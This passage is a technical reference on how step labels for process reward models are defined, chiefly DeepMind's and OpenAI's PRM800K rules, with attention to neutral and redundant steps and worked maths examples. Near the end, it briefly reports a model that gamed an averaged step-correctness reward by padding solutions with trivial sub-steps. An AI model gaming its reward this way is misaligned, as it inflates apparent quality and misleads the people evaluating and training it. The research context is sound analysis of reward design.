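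Annotators who stop at the first error don't have to decide what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* cites this ambiguity as its reason for storing only the position of the first error. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use the first error as the cutoff in *Cliff*, where they have a language model find it in each failed attempt and treat everything from there on as incorrect.

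DeepMind's training set has 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, about 6.3 per solution. The labels come from about one human judgement per solution, plus duplicates for a fifth of the problems, so they took far fewer than 9,856 judgements. A separate validation set has 913 labels on 162 solutions, for which the researchers resolved disagreements themselves.

To make the most of a small budget, the researchers labelled three solutions per problem and chose only problems where the model's majority answer was wrong. Mistakes are therefore probably more common in the labelled solutions than in the model's ordinary output.

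To qualify, annotators had to correctly judge at least three of four test solutions. Three of the researchers had agreed about the first major mistake in each one. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed. The researchers later removed the work of four annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which reduced the set from 675 problems to 530. Because the test included only solutions the researchers agreed on, it shows that the remaining annotators could apply the rule to clear cases, but not how they read "correct solution" in unclear ones.

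### Three senses of being on a path to the answer

People who label steps often describe a good step as one on a path to the answer, which can mean at least three things.

Completability means that a correct continuation of the prefix exists. The undoing clause is about this property, which depends on the problem and the prefix, not on who continues.

A step can be counted as correct if it appears in a reference solution. *GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) applies this test automatically to solutions with wrong final answers. It pairs each step with the most similar step of the reference solution and compares the numbers the two steps arrive at. A step is labelled incorrect if the numbers differ or if it has no counterpart. This can mislabel a correct step that the reference doesn't use. Suppose the reference for the pen problem goes 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31, and a solver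 starts with 12 − 5 = 7, the pens left in the opened box, and makes a mistake only later. The solver's first step would be labelled incorrect even though it is correct.

DeepMind's rule doesn't require a step to match the reference solution, but its annotators saw that solution next to the model's, and it may have influenced them. Uesato and colleagues at first also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the mistaken step. They stopped partly because the corrections tended to stay too close to the reference, even when the model was following a different valid approach. Marking a mistake probably introduces less of this bias than rewriting a step, but an annotator could still judge an unfamiliar approach more harshly.

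"The correct solution can still be reached" can mean that a particular solver would probably succeed from the current step. A value function estimates this probability, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the same probability. It depends on the solver, because a strong model may succeed from a prefix where a weak one fails. DeepMind's annotators judged whether the steps so far were right, not how likely any particular model was to finish.

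*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts a step as good if at least one of several continuations from it, written by a model called the completer, reaches the right answer. According to *SCAN* (2025), a process reward model (PRM) trained on such labels learns only the completer's potential to reach that answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the labels can be wrong, because a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a correct step.

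Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own hand labels on 160 GSM8K steps. Labels based on whether a step's numbers matched a reference solution agreed with the hand labels 75% of the time. Labels based on whether at least one of four continuations from the step reached the right answer agreed 85% of the time when a 13-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, and 86% when a 70-billion-parameter model did. Accuracy fell as they sampled more continuations, which they attributed to wrong steps passing by luck. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, the step passes 19% of the time with four continuations and 34% with eight.

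On easy problems, a solver's chance of success may often match human judgements of whether a step is correct. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, at every step, whether the finished solution would have the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that the result may not hold in other domains, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Zheng and colleagues' counts of faulty steps behind right answers show that this is less true of harder mathematics problems.

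## The three labels of PRM800K

Under DeepMind's rule, a true step passes even if it is useless or takes an hour to check, as long as a solver can still reach the correct solution from it. OpenAI's stricter rules for PRM800K let a labeller fail a true step because it is too hard to verify or a poor choice. A step that passes gets one of two labels, depending on whether it helps.

Lightman and colleagues define a step as *neutral* if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can verify easily. A step is *positive* if it meets these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is *negative*. The data file stores neutral as 0, positive as +1 and negative as −1.

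A labeller can apply this definition as a series of questions, stopping at the first "no":

| Question | Label if the answer is no | Condition it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything the step states correct? | negative | truth |
| Can a reader verify it easily? | negative | part of validity (the limit on step size) |
| Is it appropriate after the steps so far? | negative | part of validity |
| Is it a reasonable thing to write at this point? | negative | none exactly, but it rules out hopeless steps |
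| Does it move the solution forward? | neutral | progress |

A step that gets five yeses is positive.

Validity is the hardest of the four conditions to match to a question. The verification question limits the size of a step, and the context question catches steps unrelated to the earlier ones, but neither quite tests whether a step follows from them.

OpenAI did not separately ask its labellers whether the solution could still be completed from a given step, so its labels can differ from DeepMind's when a step proposes a plan. A sensible plan that later fails arguably breaks DeepMind's clause about undoing steps, but OpenAI's labellers could mark it positive.

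In the pen problem, the remark that 36 pens make 18 pairs is neutral, or negative if the labeller finds it off topic. The claim that 36 is the largest square number below 50 is negative because it is false. The step "3 + 12 = 15, so the shop starts with 36 pens" is harder to label. It is true and helpful, and a labeller can confirm it in seconds. Most labellers would presumably still mark it negative, but they would have to call it inappropriate or unreasonable, because it passes the other tests.

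### What the labellers read

Labellers worked from instructions much longer than this definition, and these call the three labels Great, Okay and Bad. OpenAI collected the data in two phases, and the instructions for phase 2 governed about 95% of the labels. They set four conditions for a Great step:

- *Correct*: nothing it states is wrong.
- *Verifiable*: the labeller needs no more than about 30 seconds to confirm it.
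- *Appropriate*: it fits the previous steps. A step that points out an earlier mistake nobody had noticed also qualifies.
- *Insightful*: a smart person might reasonably try it while solving the problem.

An Okay step is reasonable, verifiably correct and appropriate, but adds nothing of substance.

"Insightful" is a weaker requirement than progress towards the answer. A labeller could mark a step Great even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. A positive label therefore means that the step looked promising to the labeller, whether or not it reduced the number of steps left.

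In the paper's main text, Lightman and colleagues define the labels even more loosely. They call a step positive if it is "correct and reasonable", without mentioning progress, and use neutral for ambiguous cases. The instructions are probably the best guide to what the labels mean, since the labellers had them available.

The step that gives the final answer has to meet extra conditions. The answer must be right, it must clearly follow from the rest of the reasoning, and the solution must be complete. For example, a sample solution of x² + x = 0 fails because it loses a root. This is the clearest demand for validity in the instructions, and it applies only to the last step.

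### The 30-second rule

The limit on step size depends on what the labeller can follow. Labellers could use a calculator for simple sums. They could also look up a theorem, such as a trigonometric identity, if a quick web search would find it, but a step that relied on anything more obscure was Bad. A labeller who felt the need for pencil and paper was supposed to mark the step Bad for poor explanation. Labellers who were rusty in an area such as number theory could take longer than 30 seconds.

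How much a solver can skip under this rule depends on who the labellers are. In a talk OpenAI published in 2023, Hunter Lightman said the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work similar to teaching assistance but a little better paid. A step that one of them confirms in 30 seconds may take a high-school student much longer, even though MATH consists of high-school problems.

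The rule also limits the effort of confirming a claim, which can be much smaller than the effort of seeing why it follows. One of the sample problems in Lightman and colleagues is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The model rewrites the expression as a fraction, (sin 100° + 2 sin 200°)/cos 100°, and takes eighteen more lines to reach −√3. Suppose it had skipped nearly all of them and written

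sin 100° + 2 sin 200° = −√3 cos 100°.

A calculator gives 0.3008 for both sides in well under 30 seconds, but hardly anyone could tell from the previous line why they are equal. A strict labeller would call the step badly explained, while one who considered only whether it could be checked within 30 seconds could accept it.

### True steps with a negative label

The instructions list ten grounds for marking a step Bad, and only one of them is that the step states something wrong. A step is also Bad if it

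- is hard to verify;
- contains gibberish;
- contains off-topic text or a non sequitur;
- suggests something unreasonable for the problem;
- derails the conversation;
- leads to an immediately obvious dead end or goes in circles;
- starts a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop;
- relies on an external link;
- relies on a graph or picture that isn't there.

Many true steps are still Bad. Suppose a solver has to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" is true but off topic. A proposal to list every divisor of 20! and pick the largest one that divides 200,000 would also be Bad. The method would work, but 20! has 41,040 divisors and no sensible person would list them by hand. A correct formula for the exponents in the prime factorization of 20! would be Bad too if it came without explanation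 and took a page of algebra to confirm.

The file records −1 in all these cases, without the labeller's reason, so anyone who wants examples of false steps can't simply collect the negative ones. The solution's labels also stop at the first negative step. If a labeller gives −1 to a true but badly explained step, a real error further down never gets a label.

Labellers could choose "Unsure" for steps that the instructions didn't cover, and OpenAI would review the step and update the instructions. Labellers were supposed to use this option sparingly, and not for steps that fell between two labels, where they could pick whichever label seemed justifiable. For instance, the statement n! = 1 × 2 × … × n could be Great, because recalling the definition starts a solution, or Okay, because everyone knows it. A chatty compliment could be Okay or Bad, depending on whether its tone seemed odd in a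 mathematics problem. The choice between Okay and Bad matters more, because a compliment that one labeller finds odd can end the labelling of the whole solution.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to look for the first bad step in solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, which are college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. The prompt defines GOOD, OK and BAD steps in much the same way as OpenAI's instructions. Instead of the 30-second limit, it requires a step to be verifiable from common knowledge, simple calculations or a quick reference, and a step is BAD if checking it takes extensive effort.

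Zeng and colleagues then compared the model's verdicts with their own on solutions to 30 questions. They agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was entirely correct and 70% of its verdicts that a solution contained a bad step. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer, agreement on the same two groups fell to 7% and 62%. The missing definitions or the missing answer could equally explain the drop.

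### A labelled solution, step by step

OpenAI published one annotated record to explain its data format. The problem in that record is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The correct method is to factor both numbers: 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴, so the greatest common factor is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000. The model's solution has sixteen steps and ends with 320,000, which can't be right because it is larger than 200,000.

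In its first step, the model writes that the goal is to find the largest positive integer that divides both numbers evenly. The labeller gave a 0 to this step, which is correct but only restates the problem.

The next step proposes to factor both numbers into primes and look for the common ones. It also got 0, which is harder to explain, because the method is right and the instructions reserve Okay for remarks that neither add insight nor set a direction. Another labeller might well have given it +1.

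The model then writes 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴, and the labeller gave this step −1. The second equality is right, but the first is false because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. This mistake leads directly to the wrong answer.

The other thirteen steps have no labels, though several are sound. For example, the model correctly counts the factors of 2 in 20! as 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18. DeepMind's conversion would have labelled all thirteen "incorrect".

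The labeller also rated four alternatives to the faulty step:

| Alternative | Label |
|---|---|
| Use the rule that any factorial must be a multiple of "every number less than or equal to it" | 0 |
| Use a factor tree, with the factors 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁵ × 2⁴ × 5⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| Use a factor tree to find the prime factors of 200,000 | 0 |
| Use the fact that any factorial is divisible by all the primes up to the input | 0 |

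The two factor-tree steps propose the same method and differ only in the false calculation, so comparing them shows how truth alone affects the label. The alternative about multiples is less clear. The statement is true if "it" means the number before the exclamation mark and false if "it" means the factorial itself. The labeller evidently chose the reading that makes it true.

The record has seven labels, five neutral and two negative. None is positive, although the model picked a good method and carried out much of it correctly.

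Labellers knew the answer was 40,000 but did not see the reference solution, and this problem shows why. The reference solution uses only the fact that 20! has more than six factors of 2, which is all the problem requires. The model calculated the exact number. Both approaches are fine, but a labeller who could see the reference solution might have treated the full count as a detour. The answer alone doesn't suggest either approach, but it can still alert labellers to their own mistakes, as Lightman and colleagues intended. A labeller who also took 200,000 to be 2⁹ × 5⁴ would get 320,000, see that it didn't match, and look again.

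### Two phases of collection

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. For the training set, Lightman and colleagues removed labels used for quality control and labels from solutions that the labeller couldn't finish. That left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In phase 1, the model generated several candidate steps at each point in a solution and the labeller rated every one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the candidates were negative, the labeller could write a step. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels. The candidates were often repetitive, and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress.

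Birch-san (2023) reproduced a phase 1 record from July 2022 in *Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset*. The problem is to count the two-digit integers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, and the answer is 12. The labeller rated seven possible first steps. Three were versions of the remark that the numbers are two more than a multiple of 8, and one of these got +1 while the other two got 0. The solution continued from the observation that such numbers have the form 8n + 2, and the model started trying values of n. The labeller gave 35 ratings in total and spent about 18 minutes on the problem.

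Some of the ratings look like mistakes. The labeller gave −1 to a candidate step claiming that all numbers of the form 8n + 2 have two digits, but gave 0 to a reworded version of the same false claim and to a step that calls 26 a three-digit integer. The labeller also wrote a new step at this point, although six of the seven candidates had neutral ratings and the paper mentions this option only for cases where all were negative. Perhaps the labeller wanted to get the solution moving. One record is not enough to estimate an error rate, but this one suggests that a neutral label in phase 1 was not a reliable sign that a step was true.

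In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers worked through them until the first negative step. OpenAI ran this phase in ten rounds, called generations, and retrained its PRM between rounds on all the labels so far. The two phases produced very different mixtures:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

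Phase 1 has far more correct solutions than phase 2 but fewer correct steps, because labellers in phase 1 also rated many bad candidate steps that never became part of the solution, which could continue from a good one. In phase 2, a typical solution contributed a run of acceptable steps and then an error.

Phase 1 must have covered only about 1.4% of all solutions, or roughly 1,000, for the combined share of correct solutions to be as low as 14.2%. Phase 1 solutions have about 40 labels each, close to the 35 in the example, and phase 2 solutions have about 10.

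The 74.1% figure is lower than expected for solutions with a single error. If each wrong solution in phase 2 had one negative label and the average solution had ten labels, more than 90% of the labels would be positive or neutral. Lightman and colleagues don't specify whether "correct steps" includes neutral ones. If it doesn't, neutral labels could account for much of the difference. The alternatives that labellers rated after an error may also have added negative labels.

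### Why labellers saw mostly wrong solutions

The low share of correct solutions in phase 2 was deliberate. Labelling a solution with an obvious mistake is little help in training a PRM, because the PRM can probably detect that mistake already. OpenAI therefore showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. In each round, the researchers sampled several solutions per problem, used a program to find those with wrong answers, and sent the highest-scoring ones to labellers. They tried both choosing a fixed number for each problem and choosing the highest-scoring solutions across the whole dataset.

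A PRM that rates a wrong solution highly must have misjudged at least one step, so labelling that solution is likely to be informative. The paper gives examples of mistakes that even the final PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model correctly finds 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes. It then counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, and gives the answer as 1/6. But once Alice's ball arrives, Bob has two balls of that colour and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The faulty step looks easy to verify, and a hurried labeller could miss the error too.

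Some solutions in the data were less convincing. The PRM gave the 20! solution a score of only about 0.011. If that is the product of sixteen step scores, the typical step scored about 0.75. The highest-scoring wrong solution only had to score better than the other wrong solutions in the pool, and on some problems all of those may have been poor.

Labellers also saw some correct solutions. OpenAI added a few by hand, and others were included because the program that checked final answers had wrongly marked them incorrect.

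Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the collection with randomly chosen solutions, so they tested the selection method in a simulation. The large PRM replaced the human labellers and labelled solutions for training smaller PRMs. Of the selected solutions, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. They estimate that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. A single fixed PRM selected the solutions. When they retrained it between rounds, as they had in phase 2, training became unstable and the resulting models were no better. The evidence therefore supports labelling convincing wrong solutions, but not repeatedly retraining the PRM that selects them.

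The 74.1% share of correct steps describes the solutions that OpenAI chose to show labellers, not the model's ordinary output. The negative steps are probably subtler than the model's usual mistakes, because solutions with obvious errors were less likely to reach a labeller.

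## Neutral, redundant and stalling steps

Lightman and colleagues explain PRM800K's neutral label in two ways. In their appendix and the labellers' instructions, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress. In the main text, neutral marks ambiguity, for example when a step is "subtly misleading" or is a technically valid but poor suggestion.

Most people would want a checker to pass a line that repeats the question, since it does no harm, but some would want the checker to flag a misleading line, which may cause an error two lines later.

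Labellers probably used Okay both for steps that add nothing and for steps that are ambiguous. The instructions describe an Okay step as redundant, stalling or adding no value. It might repeat a fact, offer encouragement or complain that the problem is hard. But in one worked example, a solver rewrites x² + x = 0 as x(x + 1) = 0, then divides by x, on the condition that x isn't 0, to get x + 1 = 0. Labellers could mark the division Great because nothing in it is wrong, or Okay because it creates a little confusion about what happens when x is 0. The division clearly makes progress, so an Okay here has to mean that the step is ambiguous.

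The data file stores a 0 for a neutral step, whether labellers found it useless or misleading. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict the probability of each of the three labels, so a high probability of neutral can also mean either. They kept the label so that they could decide at test time whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative, but that choice applies to both kinds of step.

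### When a true step stops helping

The instructions illustrate stalling with the problem of finding the last digit of 2^10000. The solver lists powers of 2 one per step, starting with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. The last digits repeat every four powers (2, 4, 8, 6), and 10,000 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 6.

Labellers could mark the early powers of 2 Great because they help the solver understand the problem. But if the list goes on too long, the solver is putting off the important observation that there is a pattern. Labellers should switch to Okay at some point, and the instructions allow this anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10.

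Every line in the list is true, easy to check and in the same form. The lines differ only in what comes before them, so a reader can't tell whether "2^8 = 256, ends in 6" makes progress without looking at the earlier lines.

A stricter labeller could argue for switching earlier. The last digit of each power depends only on that of the previous power, so once 2^5 ends in 2, as 2^1 did, the cycle has to repeat, and calculating later powers doesn't reduce the number of steps still needed. OpenAI's rule is more generous, presumably because people like to see a pattern repeat before they trust it.

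The range has no sharp threshold. A labeller who switches at 2^6 and one who switches at 2^10 will disagree about four lines (2^6 to 2^9), although both are following the instructions. A solver who carried on to 2^40 would probably get a Bad, since under the instructions, repetitive patterns that should obviously stop also count as Bad, so one run of true statements can receive all three labels.

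Whether a step makes progress also depends on the wording of the problem, which may help settle whether restating the definition of n! is Great or Okay. The problem about 20! and 200,000 ends with that definition, so a solver who only repeats it adds nothing. In a problem that didn't include the definition, the same step might be a sensible way to start.

For steps that add only a tiny amount of insight, the instructions let the choice between Great and Okay depend on the other candidates on the screen ("other suggestions that you see"). This may be why the labeller in the phase 1 record gave +1 to one version of a remark and 0 to two others. A PRM receives the prefix and the step but not the other candidates, so it can't learn this part of the rule, and the resulting differences in labels are noise in its training data.

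The phase 1 procedure had no good way to deal with stalling, so some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Each step was acceptable by itself, so a labeller judging one step at a time had little reason to stop the solution.

### Counting neutral steps as right or wrong

Lightman and colleagues tested both ways of counting neutral steps when they used their PRM to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. They scored each step by either the probability of a positive label alone or the combined probability of positive and neutral, then scored each solution by the product or the minimum of its step scores. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen solution had the right answer.

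| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

On 500 problems, these percentages correspond to 391, 388, 387 and 389 right answers, reading across the rows. The largest gap is four problems. Even if the two strategies furthest apart differed on only four problems and one of them solved all four, the evidence would be weak, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Counting neutral steps as positive also did slightly better with the product but slightly worse with the minimum.

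Scores can change a great deal depending on whether neutral counts as positive. Suppose a PRM gives a restatement of the problem a 0.15 chance of being positive, 0.80 of being neutral and 0.05 of being negative. The step scores 0.95 if neutral counts as positive and 0.15 if it doesn't. Three such steps multiply a solution's score by 0.86 in the first case and by 0.003 in the second.

Accuracy probably changed so little because the PRM had so many solutions to choose from. If several are correct, a rule that penalises padding can still pick a short correct one. The test also grades only the final answer, which a true but useless step doesn't change. So the table suggests that the choice of rule hardly matters for picking answers from a large pool, but it doesn't show whether it matters for finding errors or training a model.

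Counting neutral steps as correct seems to help models find errors. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven language models on PRM800K's three labels. They tested them on 159 solutions that all had the right final answer, 83 of which contained a wrong step. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is chance). When they stopped counting neutral as correct, AUC for individual steps fell for all seven models, by between 3.2 and 12.9 points. For the model built on Llama-2-7B, it fell from 80.0% to 67.1%.

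This is partly a matter of definition, since the test is to find errors and a true restatement isn't one. In practice, though, someone who uses the probability of a positive label to look for mistakes will get many false alarms from steps that are correct but add nothing.

Lightman and colleagues made the same choice in their smaller experiments, where the large PRM replaced human labellers. They counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%, and as correct otherwise. A step that was almost certainly neutral was therefore labelled correct, and the smaller models were trained on only two labels.

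### A separate score for redundancy

Xia and colleagues named their scoring models ReasonEval. Instead of deciding whether neutral is good or bad, they calculate two scores for each step:

validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

The restatement with probabilities 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 gets a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.80, which seems to describe it fairly. A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps. "Validity" here means having no mistakes in calculation or logic, so it covers much of what this reference calls truth.

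In ReasonEval's redundancy score, a neutral label means "correct but useless". If labellers also gave the neutral label (0) to misleading steps, ReasonEval will tend to report those steps as redundant, even though removing one might change the rest of the solution.

Redundancy was much harder to detect than error. The model best at finding wrong steps had a step-level AUC of 92.8% for them but only 67.3% for redundant steps, and none of the seven models did better than 72.2% on redundancy. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of redundancy. They also found that models built on stronger mathematical base models were better at detecting errors, but not redundancy. That would make sense if the difficulty lies in the labels, since mathematical ability helps a model check whether 2^8 is 256, but not predict whether a particular labeller would call the step redundant.

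The score was still useful for choosing training data. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 solutions written by GPT-3.5-turbo, removed those with a redundancy above 0.15, and trained Mistral-7B on the remaining 71.9%. It solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with 20.3% after training on random subsets of the same size and 22.2% after training on all the solutions. Its solutions averaged 682 tokens, compared with 746 after training on the random subsets.

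Researchers now use ReasonEval's validity and redundancy scores to evaluate methods for shortening a model's reasoning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) reports that its method produces less redundancy than ATTNPO on all six mathematics benchmarks tested and higher validity on most of them. ReasonEval learned what counts as redundant from PRM800K, so this comparison depends on how OpenAI's labellers distinguished Great steps from Okay ones.

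A prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) separates validity from redundancy more completely. It has a language model rate each step from −1 to +1 on each measure. In its example, a solver works out 15% of 80 and writes 0.15 × 80 = 120. This step gets the lowest validity score, but its redundancy score marks it as necessary and informative. ReasonEval can't record that combination clearly because its redundancy score applies only to correct steps. It labels a wrong step negative whether the step was in a useful direction or a digression.

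### Redundant steps as errors or exclusions

Other projects have treated redundant steps as mistakes. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and asked GPT-4o to insert particular kinds of fault. Two of the benchmark's nine categories concern needless steps, with 758 solutions each. In the redundancy category, the faulty steps can be removed without affecting the correctness of the solution. In the circularity category, the reasoning loops back to an earlier step. A model has to flag these steps as errors, even though Song and colleagues accept that redundant steps "do not affect correctness".

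PRMs did badly on redundancy. The fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5 out of 100, compared with 61.5 on steps that contradict established facts. One of the strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 50.4 and 73.7 on the same two categories. Human scores were much closer together, at 80.2 and 84.8.

Song and colleagues count the low scores as a weakness of the models. Some of the gap may instead come from different rules about what counts as a correct step, because a PRM that has learned to pass every true step will fail this category however good it is at mathematics. Among open PRMs, the 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval scored highest on redundancy, at 61.0, perhaps because it learned from three labels. The 34-billion-parameter version scored only 54.8, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

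Circularity isn't obviously a form of redundancy either. A solver who turns 36 pens into 18 pairs and back into 36 pens has wasted two lines. But a solver who uses two claims to support each other has justified neither, and the fault is in validity. OpenAI's instructions rate going in circles as Bad and repeating an earlier step as only Okay.

VisualProcessBench, the benchmark in *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), has 26,950 human-labelled steps from solutions to problems that include images. Annotators labelled a step neutral if it involved no reasoning or provided no additional information, and 2,674 steps (about 10%) received this label. The models being tested had to label every step correct or incorrect, but the researchers excluded the neutral steps from the scoring.

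Leaving neutral steps out of the score is a reasonable way to avoid penalising a model for a judgement that people might make either way, but it affects what the benchmark measures. Correct steps make up 68% of scored steps. They would make up 71% if neutral steps counted as correct and 62% if neutral steps counted as incorrect. A model could also flag every harmless restatement as an error without losing any points.

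Wang and colleagues also tried an automatic version of the neutral label. They estimated the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each step, using 16 continuations each time, and trained a PRM to predict whether the step had raised the chance, left it about the same or lowered it. This PRM scored 55.0 on VisualProcessBench, while one trained to predict only whether any continuation succeeded scored 62.0 and guessing scored 50.0.

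They blame noise in the automatic labels, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If the true chance of reaching the correct answer is 50%, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has one of about 18. A step that raises the chance by 10 points would therefore often look useless or harmful.

*PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) separates useless steps from irrelevant ones. Its labellers gave 0 to a correct step that doesn't help to reach the right conclusion, and −1 to a step that is wrong or irrelevant to the context and question. Under this scheme, a restatement of the problem should get 0 and a remark about the boiling point of water should get −1, but the remark that 36 pens make 18 pairs could get either. The share of neutral labels ranged from 3% to 14% across the six datasets, all of which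 involve reasoning about quantities in text.

Li and colleagues then used only the probability of a positive label as a step's reward, so a neutral step reduces the model's reward even though it is correct. They took the t-th root of the product of the step scores, where t is the number of steps, so that a long solution isn't penalised merely for having more scores to multiply. They then multiplied the result by a factor that peaks at about four steps. With their settings, a twelve-step solution keeps only about 40% of the peak reward. This factor discourages padding without anyone having to identify it, but it also penalises a solution that needs twelve steps.

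The projects treat a true, on-topic step that adds nothing as follows:

| Project | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | neutral | Lightman and colleagues count it as positive in their main results |
| ReasonEval | valid and redundant | raises a separate redundancy score |
| PRMBench | error | a model loses points for passing it |
| VisualProcessBench | neutral | doesn't affect the score |
| Li and colleagues | neutral | lowers the reward |

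### Whether to keep a separate label

Many projects use only two labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, for example, defines step correctness as 0 or 1, whereas the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes PRM training with three classes.

There are good reasons to prefer two labels. Annotators who only have to find errors don't need to decide when a list of powers has gone on too long. People also disagree about what a solution needs. One annotation project marked a trivial science statement as necessary, while another marked the same statement as unnecessary. Lee and Hockenmaier find no consensus on how much a solver can omit.

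That disagreement is closely related to the limit on step size. A separate line for 3 × 12 = 36 is unnecessary for a reader who can go from the problem to 3 × 12 − 5 = 31 in one move, but essential for a reader who can't. If a guideline fails both large jumps and redundant steps, the solver has only a narrow range of acceptable step sizes, which differs for each reader.

But a binary label discards information that can't be recovered from the labels later. A researcher can easily change neutral labels to "correct", but finding the redundant steps among 800,000 labels marked only "correct" would mean rereading the steps. Xia and colleagues also tested a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic two-way labels. Its step-level AUC for redundant steps was 53.0%, close to chance, compared with 70.9% for ReasonEval on the same base model. The two training sets differ in other ways, but a model trained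 without redundancy labels is unlikely to learn to detect redundancy.

The stronger argument concerns training, because a model can exploit a reward that credits every correct step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a case where the reward was 40% the average correctness of the steps and 60% the verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to break simple operations into many sub-steps, and this reward performed worst of those compared. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one has an average step score of 0.75. Adding six trivial correct steps raises it to 0.90 without fixing the error. If the trivial steps scored zero, the average would fall to 0.30.

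Usefulness seems worth recording, but on a separate scale from correctness. An annotator could answer whether the step is correct and whether it adds anything, and flag misleading steps separately. This would distinguish harmless restatements, true but misleading remarks, and wrong steps on the right track, which PRM800K's neutral and negative labels conflate. Labeling would cost more, and answers about usefulness would still depend on when the annotator gives them. A definition that looks unnecessary when it first appears may be needed ten lines later. An annotator who has read the whole solution can take that into account, but a PRM scoring a step from its prefix can't.

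## Steps that are partly wrong, unjustified or incomplete

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a model has to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It subtracts 360° and correctly gets cos 208°. In the next step, a short paragraph, the model correctly writes that the cosine is symmetric about 180° but wrongly concludes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). (The correct formula, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), gives n = 152.) The model then puts 208° into the wrong formula and correctly calculates that 180° − 208° = −28°.

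The paragraph contains a true remark, a false formula and a correct subtraction. The annotators marked the paragraph as the first error, and annotators following any of the main guidelines would probably have done the same. Under the PRM800K instructions, a step that is mostly correct but also states something wrong is Bad.

This rule seems sensible because a later step may rely on any part of an earlier one. If annotators graded by the share of true claims, this paragraph would get a fairly high mark even though its formula leads to a wrong answer. But the rule makes the label depend on where the step ends.

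### One step or two

In the record that OpenAI published, the factor-tree proposal got 0 by itself and −1 when a false factorisation followed it in the same step. If the model had put a line break between the proposal and the calculation, the same text would have been a neutral step and a negative step. A PRM trained on the split version could learn that the proposal was fine, but from the single step it learns only that something in it was bad.

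Long steps also fail more often under this rule. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a step with one claim passes 98% of the time and a step with five claims passes 90%. A solution with twenty claims has a 67% chance of being free of errors, however the model divides it into steps. But the share of correct steps depends on that division, so it is hard to compare between models that write steps of different lengths.

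Some projects try to keep steps short. Yeadon and colleagues told their models to perform one logical operation per step. Pandit and colleagues discarded solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps.

### Slips and false asides

Suppose a solver starts the pen problem with "12 is prime, and 3 × 12 = 36". The remark about 12 is false, but nothing in the problem depends on it.

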